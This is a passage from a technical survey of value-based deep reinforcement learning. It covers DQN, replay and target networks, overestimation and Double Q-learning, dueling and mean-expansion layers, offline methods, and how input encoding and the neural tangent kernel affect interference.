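The tree relies on the error of 0.1. If the features express Q* exactly and nothing is random, Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that an agent needs only about as many informative episodes as there are features. With randomness, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2021) proved an exponential lower bound even when the features express Q* exactly and the agent has a simulator that it can restart from any state. Their processes have a very large number of actions. A clear gap in value between the best and second-best action makes the problem tractable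 with such a simulator, but Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) proved that the gap does not help an agent that must explore from the start of each episode.

Learning from a fixed record of another agent's behaviour raises a similar difficulty. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) showed that the number of samples needed to evaluate a policy can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the features can represent every policy's values and the data cover all directions in feature space. Each step back through time multiplies small errors in the fit.

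Rawat sorts the assumptions that avoid these bounds into two kinds. The first is **completeness**, which requires that the Bellman update of any values the features can express is also expressible. The features in the two-state example can express the true values, 0 and 0, but they are not complete, because the update of w and 2w is 2γw and 0, which no single weight can produce unless w = 0. Completeness holds if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, since the update of any function is then linear too. It is a demanding assumption, and adding features can break it, because the updates of all the newly expressible functions must also be expressible.

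The second kind is coverage of the states and actions that a good policy would reach. Methods that learn from a fixed record often reduce their estimates where data are scarce, and those that do need the record to cover only one good policy. In the tree, one recorded visit to the rewarded ending would be enough, but without it even trillions of records of other endings almost certainly would not be.

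## Deep Q-networks and their variants

A deep Q-network learns its features from the raw input along with the action values, instead of using hand-designed ones. The convergence conditions for linear features no longer apply, and the network combines all three parts of the deadly triad. Much of DQN's design and many later changes to it address the resulting instabilities.

### The network and its training

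The 2013 version of DQN passes its stack of four shrunken greyscale frames through three hidden layers. The first two are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image and use the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to the ball does so anywhere on the screen. The first layer has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, moving in steps of 4, and the second has 32 filters of 4 by 4, moving in steps of 2. Together they produce 2,592 numbers. A fully connected layer, in which every unit receives all of these numbers, turns them into the 256 learned features. The network has about 680,000 weights, 98% of them in the fully connected layer that produces these features.

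Some earlier designs took the action as part of the input, so they needed a separate pass through the network for each action. Mnih and colleagues gave the network one output per action, and a single pass then supplies every value that the maximum needs. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts ε-greedily, with ε falling from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
2. It stores the step, as (situation, action, reward, next situation), in a replay buffer of limited size.
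3. It draws 32 stored steps at random.
4. For each one it computes the Q-learning target y and takes a gradient step on (y − Q(s, a))².

This is the semi-gradient update again, with a network in place of the weighted sum.

Scores differ greatly between games, so Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, which let them use one step size for all games. This clipping also changes the task. In the two-room example, taking now gives a reward of 1 in both rooms, so going up is worth 0.9 and going down is worth 1.9. The agent goes down and earns 2.8 in unclipped rewards instead of 9.

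With the same settings for all seven games, the 2013 network beat every earlier method on six of them and a human expert on three. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues published a larger version in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. It has a third convolutional layer, 512 learned features and more than twice as many weights. It trained on each of 49 games for 200 million frames, about 38 days of play at normal speed. On 29 of the games, its score was more than three quarters of a professional games tester's.

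### Replay and the target network

Successive frames of a game are nearly identical. A network trained on them in order would make many gradient updates on almost the same input, and because all states share the same weights, each update would also shift its values for states that had not appeared recently. Training on stored transitions drawn at random breaks up these runs of similar data.

Replay also weakens a feedback loop between the policy and the data. Mnih and colleagues describe an agent whose best action is currently to move left, so most of its new data come from the left side of the screen. If an update makes moving right look better, most new data will come from the right side instead. A buffer mixes the experience of many past policies, so its contents change slowly. Replay also reuses data. The 2015 version makes one update of 32 samples for every four steps, so it uses each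 step about eight times. Because the data come from old policies, replay requires an off-policy method, which is why Mnih and colleagues chose Q-learning.

The 2015 version added a target network, which changes the target to

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q⁻(s′, a′)

Q⁻ comes from the old copy of the weights, which the algorithm refreshes after every 10,000 updates. If the current weights set the target instead, an update that raises Q(s, a) would usually also raise the values for the next, very similar frame, and so raise its own target. The old copy keeps the targets fixed between refreshes, so learning becomes a series of ordinary fitting problems, much like successive rounds of value iteration. As the two-state example showed, this slows divergence but cannot rule it out.

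Mnih and colleagues tested both parts in shorter runs of 10 million frames. These are some of the scores:

| Game | Both | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

In Breakout, almost all of the gain comes from replay. In Seaquest, the agent needs both replay and the target network, and the target network alone does slightly better than replay alone.

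### Why the maximum overestimates

If a state has ten actions, all truly worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest estimate is about 1.54 on average. Each estimate is right on average, but taking the maximum selects the action with the highest error. The average excess is 0.56 with two actions and 1.82 with the 18 actions of some Atari games.

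Bootstrapping then passes the excess back to earlier states, where the next maximum adds to it. If every state had ten such actions with errors of this size, the total excess D would satisfy D = γ(D + 1.54), so D would be about 152 at γ = 0.99.

Errors in the estimated action values can cause overestimation even if they aren't random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers m actions of equal true value whose estimation errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C. It proves that the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this minimum is 1/3, and it occurs when nine estimates are too high by 1/3 and the tenth is too low by 3.

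"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" (van Hasselt et al., 2016) shows that overestimation can occur even without noise. In one example, the state is a position on a line, and at each position all ten actions have the same true value. A polynomial is fitted for each action to the exact true values at a few positions, with different positions left out for different actions. The maximum of the ten curves lies above the true value almost everywhere. Ninth-degree polynomials fit the sampled positions perfectly, unlike sixth-degree ones, but they have larger errors between those positions and overestimate more. A more flexible representation can therefore make overestimation worse when data are limited.

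Overestimation does harm when it is uneven, since raising every value by the same amount would not change the greedy policy. Suppose room 2 of the two-room example has ten actions that each give a reward of 2, and the agent's estimates for them have a standard deviation of 5, while its values for room 1 are exact. The highest estimate in room 2 is then 9.7 on average, so going down appears to be worth about 9.7, more than the 9 for going up, only because room 2 has more actions whose values could be overestimated.

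### Double Q-learning

The maximum does two jobs with one set of estimates: it selects an action and it reports that action's value. Van Hasselt's 2010 algorithm, Double Q-learning, separates them by keeping two tables, Q₁ and Q₂. At each step, a coin flip decides which table to update. If it is Q₁, the target is

r + γ · Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest value in Q₁(s′, ·)

The tables learn from different steps, so an action that looks good in Q₁ by luck is no more likely than the others to look good in Q₂. In the state with ten actions whose true values are all 0, the average of Q₂(s′, a*) is 0, the correct value.

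When actions differ in value, double Q-learning tends to underestimate the maximum. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and their estimates have independent errors with standard deviation 1. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20, an overestimate of 0.20. Double Q-learning selects the worse action 24% of the time, so its estimate averages 0.76, an underestimate of 0.24. In tabular learning, both biases shrink as the estimation errors shrink, and both ordinary and double Q-learning converge to Q*.

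Double DQN applies the idea to a deep network at almost no cost, because DQN already has a second set of weights. The current network selects the action and the target network evaluates it:

y = r + γ · Q⁻(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest value in Q(s′, ·)

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN substantially overestimated action values in some Atari games, even though the games were deterministic. Double DQN estimated values more accurately and scored much higher in several of them.

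Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation, because its target network is an older copy of the current one and shares many of its errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) returned to the 2010 double Q-learning algorithm and trained two sets of action values on different samples, using each to evaluate the other. Their main version, a single network with two output layers, outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less.

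They also tried two entirely separate networks, which mostly underestimated the action values. This suggests that shared hidden layers cause some of the remaining overestimation, since two output layers that use the same features tend to make the same mistakes. However, the shared layers also receive twice as much data per update, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing. The version with shared layers did slightly better on the median game, despite overestimating more.

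### Sharing value between actions

In many game situations the choice of action hardly matters, so the action values are close together. In Seaquest, one trained Double DQN agent had an average action value of 15 and an average gap of 0.04 between its best and second-best action, so an error of 0.3% is enough to change the greedy choice.

Dueling networks, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2016, split the last layers into two streams. One computes a single number V for the situation, and the other computes an advantage A for each action. The network combines them as

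Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − (average of A(s, ·) over all actions)

Subtracting the mean advantage is necessary because adding 5 to V and taking 5 from every advantage would otherwise leave Q unchanged, so the data could not determine either stream. Because the actions share V, training on one also changes the values of the others. Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) work out the corresponding rule for a table in *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values*. With four actions, an update that would move one entry by 1 in ordinary Q-learning moves the chosen action's value by 1.75 and each of the other three by 0.75.

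The mean-expansion layer achieves a similar effect without a second stream. In *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) add it after the network's usual output, z. The layer multiplies the mean of z by a constant k and adds the result to every entry. For z = (3, 1) and k = 2, the mean is 2, so the layer adds 4 to each entry, and the action values are q = (7, 5).

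The difference between the two actions is still 2, but the network has to produce much smaller numbers. The squared length of its output z is 10, while that of the action values q is 74. Networks start with outputs near zero and change them in small steps, so smaller outputs take less time to learn. The layer also spreads each update across both actions. In this example, a step that would raise the first action value by 0.1 without the layer raises it by 0.5 and the second by 0.4, so most of the update goes to the part of the value that the actions share.

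Nagarajan and colleagues tested the layer on 57 Atari games with five runs each, setting k to the number of actions. By the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, DQN with the layer passed plain DQN's best result in less than 40% of the training time. It overestimated action values less in every game, and in most games the gap between the best two actions grew relative to the size of the values. The reduction in overestimation has no explanation yet. Performance collapses if k is too large, so Nagarajan and colleagues recommend k = 1 when there are very many actions.

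Dueling DQN did not beat plain DQN in the same test, contrary to the 2016 result. The new comparison used a more recent optimiser, Adam, and a squared-error loss, which may already provide much of the benefit that the dueling streams once added. A variant by Daley and colleagues did better than the mean-expansion layer, but it needs extra weights and a changed loss. It keeps the two streams and penalises large outputs instead of subtracting the mean.

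### Better samples and better targets

**Prioritised replay** draws informative steps more often. The probability of drawing a step is proportional to |error|^ω, where the error is the difference between target and estimate when the algorithm last used that step. With ω = 0.5, a step with an error of 4 comes up twice as often as one with an error of 1. Because this distorts the data, the algorithm gives frequently drawn steps smaller updates. Steps with random outcomes keep a large error, so the algorithm may go on replaying them when there is nothing left to learn.

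**Multi-step targets** add up n real rewards before bootstrapping:

r₁ + γ·r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₙ + γⁿ · max over a′ of Q(s₊ₙ, a′)

where s₊ₙ is the state n steps later. Take the four-cell corridor with a reward of 10 at the end, and suppose that the agent can tell the cells apart and all values start at 0. After one walk to the goal, one-step targets have changed only the value of the last cell. Three-step targets for the last three cells are 10, 9 and 8.1, so the reward reaches all of them at once. The cost is that the n rewards reflect what the agent did, not what it should have done. If an agent in the two-room example goes up and then leaves room 1 with nothing, the two-step target for going up is 0, while the true value is 9.

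**Distributional learning** predicts the whole distribution of returns for each action. The version that Bellemare, Dabney and Munos published in 2017 uses 51 fixed returns, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and the network outputs a probability for each. To build a target, the algorithm takes the distribution for the best next action, multiplies each return by γ and adds the reward. When a result falls between two of the fixed returns, the algorithm divides its probability between them. With a reward of 0 and γ = 0.99, a return of 2 becomes 1.98, and 95% of its probability goes to 2.0 and 5% to 1.6. Training then brings the predicted probabilities closer to the target ones. The agent still chooses the action with the highest mean return. Implicit quantile networks (IQN), a 2018 successor, drop the fixed returns and learn the distribution's quantiles instead.

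*Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined these three methods with Double DQN, dueling streams and noisy layers, which replace ε-greedy exploration with random noise in the weights. On 57 games, the combined agent matched DQN's best median score after 7 million frames and passed all its published competitors within 44 million. When Hessel and colleagues removed one component at a time, removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets hurt the most, and the full agent beat both reduced versions in 53 of the 57 games. Removing the dueling streams or the double correction made little difference to the median.

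A plausible explanation for the small effect of the double correction is that the agent already underestimated many returns. Its estimates were averages over returns between −10 and 10, so they could not exceed 10, but actual returns often did. A component's value thus depends on which others are present. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that Obando-Ceron and Castro argued in a 2021 re-examination that smaller benchmarks can reveal different interactions.

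### How often the values diverge

Linear examples of divergence are mostly artificial, and DQN works although it combines all three elements of the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) measured how often the triad causes problems in practice. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, using all 336 combinations of four kinds of target, three numbers of steps before bootstrapping (1, 3 and 10), four network sizes and seven forms of prioritisation. They ran each combination three times per game, for about 20 million frames per run.

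Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues called any estimate beyond 100 **soft divergence**. It was common, and estimates frequently rose above a million. But they never became infinite, and typically fell back below 100 later in training.

A small change to the two-state example reproduces this pattern. If the values are w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and the agent learns both u and w, the values first appear to diverge and then settle at 0, which is correct. The extra weight lets the agent move the two values apart. This may partly explain why networks with many weights recover where a single weight does not.

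The kind of target made a large difference. With plain Q-learning targets, which have no separate network, 61% of runs diverged softly. If the target network selected the action and the current network evaluated it, the figure was 33%. In Double DQN, where the roles are the other way round, it was about 10%, so both reducing overestimation and bootstrapping from a separate network help. The other choices had these effects:

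| Target | Change | Soft divergence before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1 step to 10 steps before bootstrapping | 94% | 21% |
| Q-learning | Small network to larger one | 53% | 67% |
| Q-learning | Uniform replay to strong prioritisation | 52% | 77% |
| Double Q-learning | Uniform replay to strong prioritisation | 2% | 23% |

Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable, since they can behave more like a table. With Q-learning targets, larger networks were instead less stable, but they scored higher. Settings with unrealistic action values generally performed worse, though some runs had values around 1,000 and still ranked the actions well. The best setting combined 10-step targets, a large network and uniform replay with the plain Q-learning target.

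Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, describe a "self-reinforcing trap" that begins when an action earns a positive reward. Training raises that action's value in the current frame and also in the next one, because the two frames look almost the same and the network uses the same output weights for both. The maximum then selects the same action, which raises the target, and the cycle repeats. If training kept replaying this one step and nothing opposed the loop, the value would rise to r/(1 − γ). For a single reward of 1 at γ = 0.99, that is 100, while the true return is roughly 1.

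As evidence, they counted how often the greedy action in the next frame of the game Alien matched the action the agent had just taken. With 18 actions and batches of 32 steps, chance would give about two matches per batch, and the count stayed well above that. This is suggestive at best, since in many games the right action is often the same from one frame to the next. Their algorithm limits how much bootstrapping can amplify a value, averages several value estimates and keeps individual weights from growing out of proportion. It is competitive on Atari-100K, a benchmark that allows only about two hours of play per game.

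### Learning from a fixed record

In all these experiments the agent kept playing, so when it overvalued an action, it could try the action, see a poor result and lower the value. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed dataset and cannot make this correction.

Suppose that the data for the two-room example come from someone who always takes in room 1. The agent learns that taking is worth 10. It has no data on leaving, but the network still outputs a value for it, say 12. This is the maximum, so the target for going up becomes 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 instead of 9. Leaving once would reveal the mistake, but the agent never gets to try it, and more copies of the same data do not help. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup described this failure in 2019 and called it extrapolation error. Taking the maximum makes it much worse than ordinary inaccuracy, because the maximum tends to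 pick the most overvalued untried action.

Conservative methods push the values of untried actions down. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error:

β · [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action) ]

The first term is a smooth version of the maximum, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the value of taking is 10 and that of leaving is 12, a gradient step on the penalty lowers the value of leaving and raises that of taking by the same amount. The reward data then bring the value of taking back to 10, but nothing raises the value of leaving again. Once the value of leaving has dropped to 5, the penalty's gradient is less than 1% of its maximum. Kumar and colleagues proved that a strong enough penalty keeps the estimated value of the learned policy from exceeding its true value. However,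 the penalty also makes the agent undervalue good actions that are rare in the record.

In-sample methods never evaluate untried actions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) fits a state value V only to the values of recorded actions, and penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If the data for room 1 contain taking (10) and leaving (0) equally often, and underestimates count nine times as much, V settles at 9, where 0.9 × (10 − V) = 0.1 × V. Equal weights would give the average, 5. The target is then r + γ·V(s′), where V(s′) approximates the maximum over recorded actions. Neither approach can find a good action that is missing from the data.

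### Doing without replay, and classifying instead of regressing

Replay buffers and target networks use memory and slow learning, and researchers have found ways to train without them. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) run many copies of a game in parallel. The copies are at different points in play, so each batch is varied without a buffer. The researchers replace the target network with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size for each input.

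The two-state example helps show why this works. Its weight diverges because the second state's feature is twice as large as the first's. If both features had length 1, each update would multiply w by 1 + α(γ − 1), or 0.999, and w would shrink. With a single feature, this rescaling would make the two states indistinguishable, but vectors of hundreds of features can still differ in direction. Gallici and colleagues proved that such normalisation, combined with a penalty on large weights, can make learning converge without a target network, even on off-policy data. Their algorithm was competitive with Rainbow on Atari and up to 50 times faster than DQN.

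*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) changes the loss from regression to classification. It divides the range of possible values into bins and trains the network to assign a probability to each bin. Each target number is turned into a narrow bell curve, and a bin's target probability is the share of the curve that falls inside it. Unlike in distributional learning, the target is still one expected value, and the spread around it is artificial. With a squared error, the gradient grows with the error, so a badly wrong target can produce a very large gradient, whereas the gradient at each output of a classifier stays between −1 and 1. The change improved results on Atari, robot manipulation and chess without search, especially with large networks.

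It is less clear how much of the gain depends on the loss itself. Nagarajan and colleagues' 2026 paper cites evidence that plain DQN with Adam and a squared error matches distributional agents on Atari.

### Long horizons

A one-step target passes information back one step at a time, and any bias in the target accumulates. If every update makes its target too high by 0.1, γ is 0.999, and a reward lies 1,000 steps ahead, the first action's value is too high by about 63. With 10-step targets, the chain has only 100 updates, so the error is about 6.

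Researchers disagree about whether Q-learning can overcome this with more data and larger networks. Seohong Park argued in a 2025 essay, *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, that it cannot in its present form. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested the claim in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using offline datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many standard methods stopped improving far below the best possible performance. Methods that shortened the horizon, either with multi-step targets or by splitting the task into subgoals, did much better on the same data. The agents learned only from fixed datasets, so these experiments don't show what happens when an agent can correct its values by acting.

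Results on Atari games show that value learning can cope with long delays before a reward, but with a very large amount of training data. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Agent57, a 2020 agent that succeeded on 57 games with the help of a meta-controller. The meta-controller chose during training how much to explore and how heavily to discount future rewards. Agent57 needed nearly 80 billion frames to pass the human benchmark in every game, about 400 times as many as DQN used per game.

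Lintunen and Machado (2026) report the most recent results in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. Their agent, Wayfarer, combines Rainbow's components with IQN and learns extended behaviours, called options, alongside single moves. Choosing an option counts as one decision, which shortens the chain of updates. In the game Private Eye, reaching an important item takes about 600 correct moves in a row, but within 6% of the training time Wayfarer had learned a single option that gets there.

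Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on the ten Atari games where progress has been slowest, with 200 million frames per game. It outperformed Rainbow and IQN and matched DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game and trains inside it. In a shorter test, adding the options raised the median score by a factor of 2.5 but the mean by a factor of only 1.2. Wayfarer's median was 69% of the human score, and no agent scored above zero in Pitfall!.

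## How the encoding of the input changes the learned values

A deep Q-network builds its features from the numbers it receives, and the same observation can be encoded as numbers in many ways. Two encodings that carry the same information can still lead to different action values, because the encoding determines which other states each update affects.

Suppose a linear learner with no constant term has a single weight w and receives the state's number as input, so its estimate for state s is w·s. The step size is 0.1, and the estimate for state 3 is too low by 1. The update adds 0.1 × 1 × 3 = 0.3 to w, which raises the value of state 3 by 0.9 and the value of state 1 by 0.3, although the agent was not in state 1. With a one-hot input, the learner has one weight per state, and the same error raises only the third weight, by 0.1. The table adds a third encoding, the state's number minus 2.

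| Input for states 1, 2 and 3 | Change in state 1 | Change in state 2 | Change in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| −1, 0, 1 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |

**Interference** is the change in one state's value caused by an update at another. It speeds up learning when both states need a correction in the same direction, and otherwise it damages values that were already right. Subtracting 2 from every input removes no information, but it reverses the direction in which state 1's value moves.

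Interference can also leave a permanent error. Suppose the learner in the two-room example has one weight for "take" and the room number as its only input. If it updates equally often in both rooms, the weight settles at 2.8, which values taking at 2.8 in room 1 and 5.6 in room 2, when the true values are 10 and 2. Even if the start room has its own entries, the learner then values going up at 2.5 and going down at 6.0, so the greedy agent goes down. A one-hot input gives the correct values. Adding a constant term does too, since a straight line can pass through any two points. But if a third room, numbered 3, also gave a reward of 10, the best-fitting line would give 7.3 for all three rooms.

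A network with hidden layers can compute nonlinear functions of its input, so it could represent the right values from any of these encodings. The encoding still affects how long the network takes to learn those values and how much each update disrupts its other estimates.

### The scale of the inputs

In the first row of the table, an update moves the value of state s by 0.1 × s² times its error. For state 5 this is 2.5 times the error, so an estimate that is too low by 1 becomes too high by 1.5, then too low by 2.25. The estimate diverges even though its target is fixed. A learner that also has to handle state 10 needs a step size below 0.02, so each update at state 1 corrects less than 2% of the error. Changing the unit of an input from metres to centimetres makes each update to its weight change the value by 10,000 times as much.

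Inputs with different ranges cause the same problem within a single state. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The state consists of a position between −1.2 and 0.6 and a velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. The largest velocity is about 17 times smaller in magnitude than the largest position, so the weight on velocity can take about 300 times longer to learn, even though the car's speed determines whether it reaches the top.

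The usual way to normalize an input is to subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation. For a fixed dataset, these statistics can be computed once, but a learning agent keeps reaching new states, which changes them. A reading of 5 becomes 1 when the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, but it becomes 0 once the mean has risen to 5. The network then gives the same state a different value, even though its weights have not changed.

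Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *NASDAQ*, measured the effect of normalising the inputs of a value learner that works with a separate policy network, because its actions are continuous. The inputs were physical quantities describing simulated bodies, and the tests covered 28 control tasks and five locomotion tasks. Simple normalisation used all past observations. The adaptive version averaged statistics from each episode, gave recent episodes more weight, and skipped episodes with unusually low returns. These are the average scores without any of the paper's other additions:

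| Inputs | 28 control tasks | 5 locomotion tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 593 | 1.29 |
| Simple normalisation | 713 | 1.63 |
| Adaptive normalisation | 744 | 1.55 |

Most of the gain comes from normalising at all. On the locomotion tasks, even that gain is uncertain, because the interquartile means were close, at 1.35, 1.40 and 1.30.

Normalisation cannot fix an encoding that puts neighbouring states far apart. A pole's angle, measured from upright, jumps from π to −π as the pole swings through the bottom. Angles of 3.1 and −3.1 radians are only about five degrees apart, but they lie at opposite ends of the input range. Replacing the angle with its cosine and sine gives (−0.999, 0.042) and (−0.999, −0.042), which are as close as the positions themselves.

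In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) used this encoding on a physical cart that has to swing up and balance a pole. Their method updates neural fitted Q-iteration, a 2005 forerunner of DQN. They updated the input scaling every ten episodes for the first half of training and then froze it, so that each state kept the same input. In all five runs, the agent learned to balance the pole within 120 episodes, or about 40 minutes of interaction. They also enlarged the network and changed its optimiser and training schedule, so the improvement over the 2005 method can't be attributed to the encoding alone.

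The action can also be part of the input. Neural fitted Q-iteration takes the action as a numerical input, so an update for one motor speed also changes the values of similar speeds. DQN instead has a separate output for each action. Lange and colleagues compared the two designs on the cart and found no significant difference. The best policy appeared after an average of 93 episodes with the action as an input (five runs) and 115 with separate outputs (three runs).

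### Overlapping gradients

The table of changes in the linear learner has a counterpart for any network. For each state-action pair, the gradient of the action value lists how much the value would change per unit change in each weight. If the agent updates at pair j, the value of pair i changes by approximately

α · k(i, j) · (error at j)

where k(i, j) is the dot product of the two gradients. Jacot and colleagues introduced this function in 2018 as the **neural tangent kernel**. For a linear learner, the gradient is the feature vector itself, so k is 3 × 1 = 3 for states 3 and 1 with numbered inputs and 0 with one-hot inputs.

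In a neural network, the kernel also depends on the current weights. For example, a single hidden unit that replaces negative numbers with zero gives Q(x) = v · max(0, w·x). With v = 2 and w = 1, the gradient with respect to (v, w) is (3, 6) at x = 3, (1, 2) at x = 1, and (0, 0) at x = −1. An update at x = 3 therefore changes the value at x = 1, where the kernel is 15, but not at x = −1, where it is 0. Because these gradients depend on v and w, the kernel changes when the weights do.

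Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, used the kernel to ask when an update still brings the values closer to Q*. Let ρᵢ be the share of the data that comes from pair i. They proved that, with a fixed kernel, the averaged update is a contraction towards Q* if every pair i satisfies two conditions:

- α · k(i, i) · ρᵢ < 1
- (1 + γ) · Σ over j ≠ i of |k(i, j)| · ρⱼ ≤ (1 − γ) · k(i, i) · ρᵢ

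The first condition prevents an update from overshooting its own target. The second limits the combined interference from all other pairs. Its factors come from comparing two tables of values that differ by at most d. At another pair j, the estimates differ by up to d and the targets by up to γd, so the update at j can widen the gap at i in proportion to (1 + γ)d. The update at i itself narrows a gap of d in proportion to at least (1 − γ)d, because the targets there differ by at most γd. When this narrowing is at least as large as the total interference, the largest gap cannot grow, and it shrinks if the inequality is strict.

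At γ = 0.9, the combined interference from all other pairs may be at most 5.3% as strong as the pair's own update. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.5%. A full table has no interference, so it meets the conditions if every pair appears in the data and the step size is small enough. Achiam and colleagues call the limit on interference "extremely restrictive" and consider practical networks unlikely to satisfy it. The limit is also far from necessary for convergence. The two-state example with features 1 and 2 violates it for every mix of data at γ = 0.99, but its weight converged when the agent updated on both steps equally often.

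Achiam and colleagues use the condition mainly to identify what can go wrong. One danger they describe is that strong interference and extrapolation error can reinforce each other. When a network has little interference, the values of untried actions stay near their initial estimates, which are wrong but stable. Strong interference can raise these values along with those of actions in the data, and bootstrapping then feeds the increase into later updates.

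The PreQN algorithm cancels interference between state-action pairs within each training batch. Suppose two pairs have kernel values k(i, i) = 1 and k(i, j) = 0.5, and their errors are 1 and 0. An ordinary update moves the second value half as far as the first. PreQN replaces the errors with 1.33 and −0.67, which moves the first value by the full amount and leaves the second unchanged. PreQN learned simulated robot control stably without a target network and matched or exceeded the best methods of 2019, but inverting the kernel matrix for each batch takes a lot of computation.

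### Tile coding and binning

Changing the input can reduce interference with less computation. In *Two Geometric Input Transformation Methods for Fast Online Reinforcement Learning with Neural Nets*, Ghiassian, Yu and colleagues (2018) trace much of the interference to the shape of a hidden unit's response. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero is active on one whole side of a dividing line (or plane, with more inputs). If the input is a raw position and velocity, each unit therefore responds to a large part of the state space, and an update in one corner changes values far away.

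**Tile coding**, which Albus invented in the 1970s, covers the state space with several overlapping grids, each shifted slightly. The input has one entry per tile, equal to 1 if the state lies in that tile and 0 otherwise. Three grids of four by four tiles turn a position and velocity into 48 numbers, three of which are 1. A unit with weight 1 on those three tiles, weight 0 on the rest and a constant of −2 outputs 1 where all three tiles overlap and 0 everywhere else. The unit can therefore respond to one small patch of the state space, which no unit can do with the raw input.

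Ghiassian, Yu and colleagues also test a shorter encoding, which appends a 1 to the raw input and rescales the result to a fixed length. This places every state on a sphere. A single number x becomes a point on a circle, with 1/√(1 + x²) as its second coordinate. A unit with weight 1 on that coordinate and a constant of −0.9 is active only for x between about −0.48 and 0.48. This encoding adds only one dimension, and in their tests it did as well as tile coding.

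Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested such encodings on Mountain Car and on Acrobot, in which a two-link gymnast has to swing its feet above a bar. They compared three kinds of input:

- raw numbers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1;
- binned numbers, with each dimension separately turned into a one-hot vector of 20 bins (Mountain Car) or 32 (Acrobot);
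- tile-coded inputs from eight overlapping grids, 128 numbers for Mountain Car and 512 for Acrobot.

They fed each of these to five learning systems. The simplest was a plain network trained by gradient steps, and the others added replay, the Adam optimiser, both, or both plus a target network. For each system they tried many step sizes, ran every setting 30 times and compared the best settings. The learner was SARSA, not Q-learning, with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reached the goal. In a third task, they estimated the values of a fixed policy in Mountain Car.

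Both encodings always did at least as well as raw inputs, and in most cases the agents learned much faster with them. All 30 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, 27 of them with p-values below 0.00002. The other three had p-values between 0.01 and 0.03, and all came from systems that already used both replay and Adam. The encodings also made the results less sensitive to the step size, which matters in practice because few users can try more than a dozen values.

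To check whether interference explained the gains, Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues took the kernel between pairs of states and divided it by the lengths of the two gradients. Both encodings lowered this value in almost all cases. Wider networks also lowered it, while extra layers made little difference. The measurement only works with a fixed policy, so the link between lower interference and better control is plausible but unproven.

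The 2018 experiments on Acrobot compared a network with raw inputs to a network and a linear learner with tile-coded inputs, at several settings of λ. The methods performed more alike as λ grew and the targets relied less on bootstrapping. This suggests that interference harms learning mainly through bootstrapping, when an unintended change in one value becomes part of the target for another.

### Spectral bias and Fourier features

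A second weakness of networks with raw inputs is that they learn the slowly varying parts of a function much faster than the rapidly varying ones, a tendency known as **spectral bias**. *Spectral methods* (2026) explains this using the neural tangent kernel, at least for some architectures and evenly spread data. Any function can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the kernel determines how fast the network learns each wave. Suppose each training step removes 10% of the remaining error for a slow wave and 0.1% for a fast one. After 50 steps, 0.5% of the slow wave's error is left and 95% of the fast one's.

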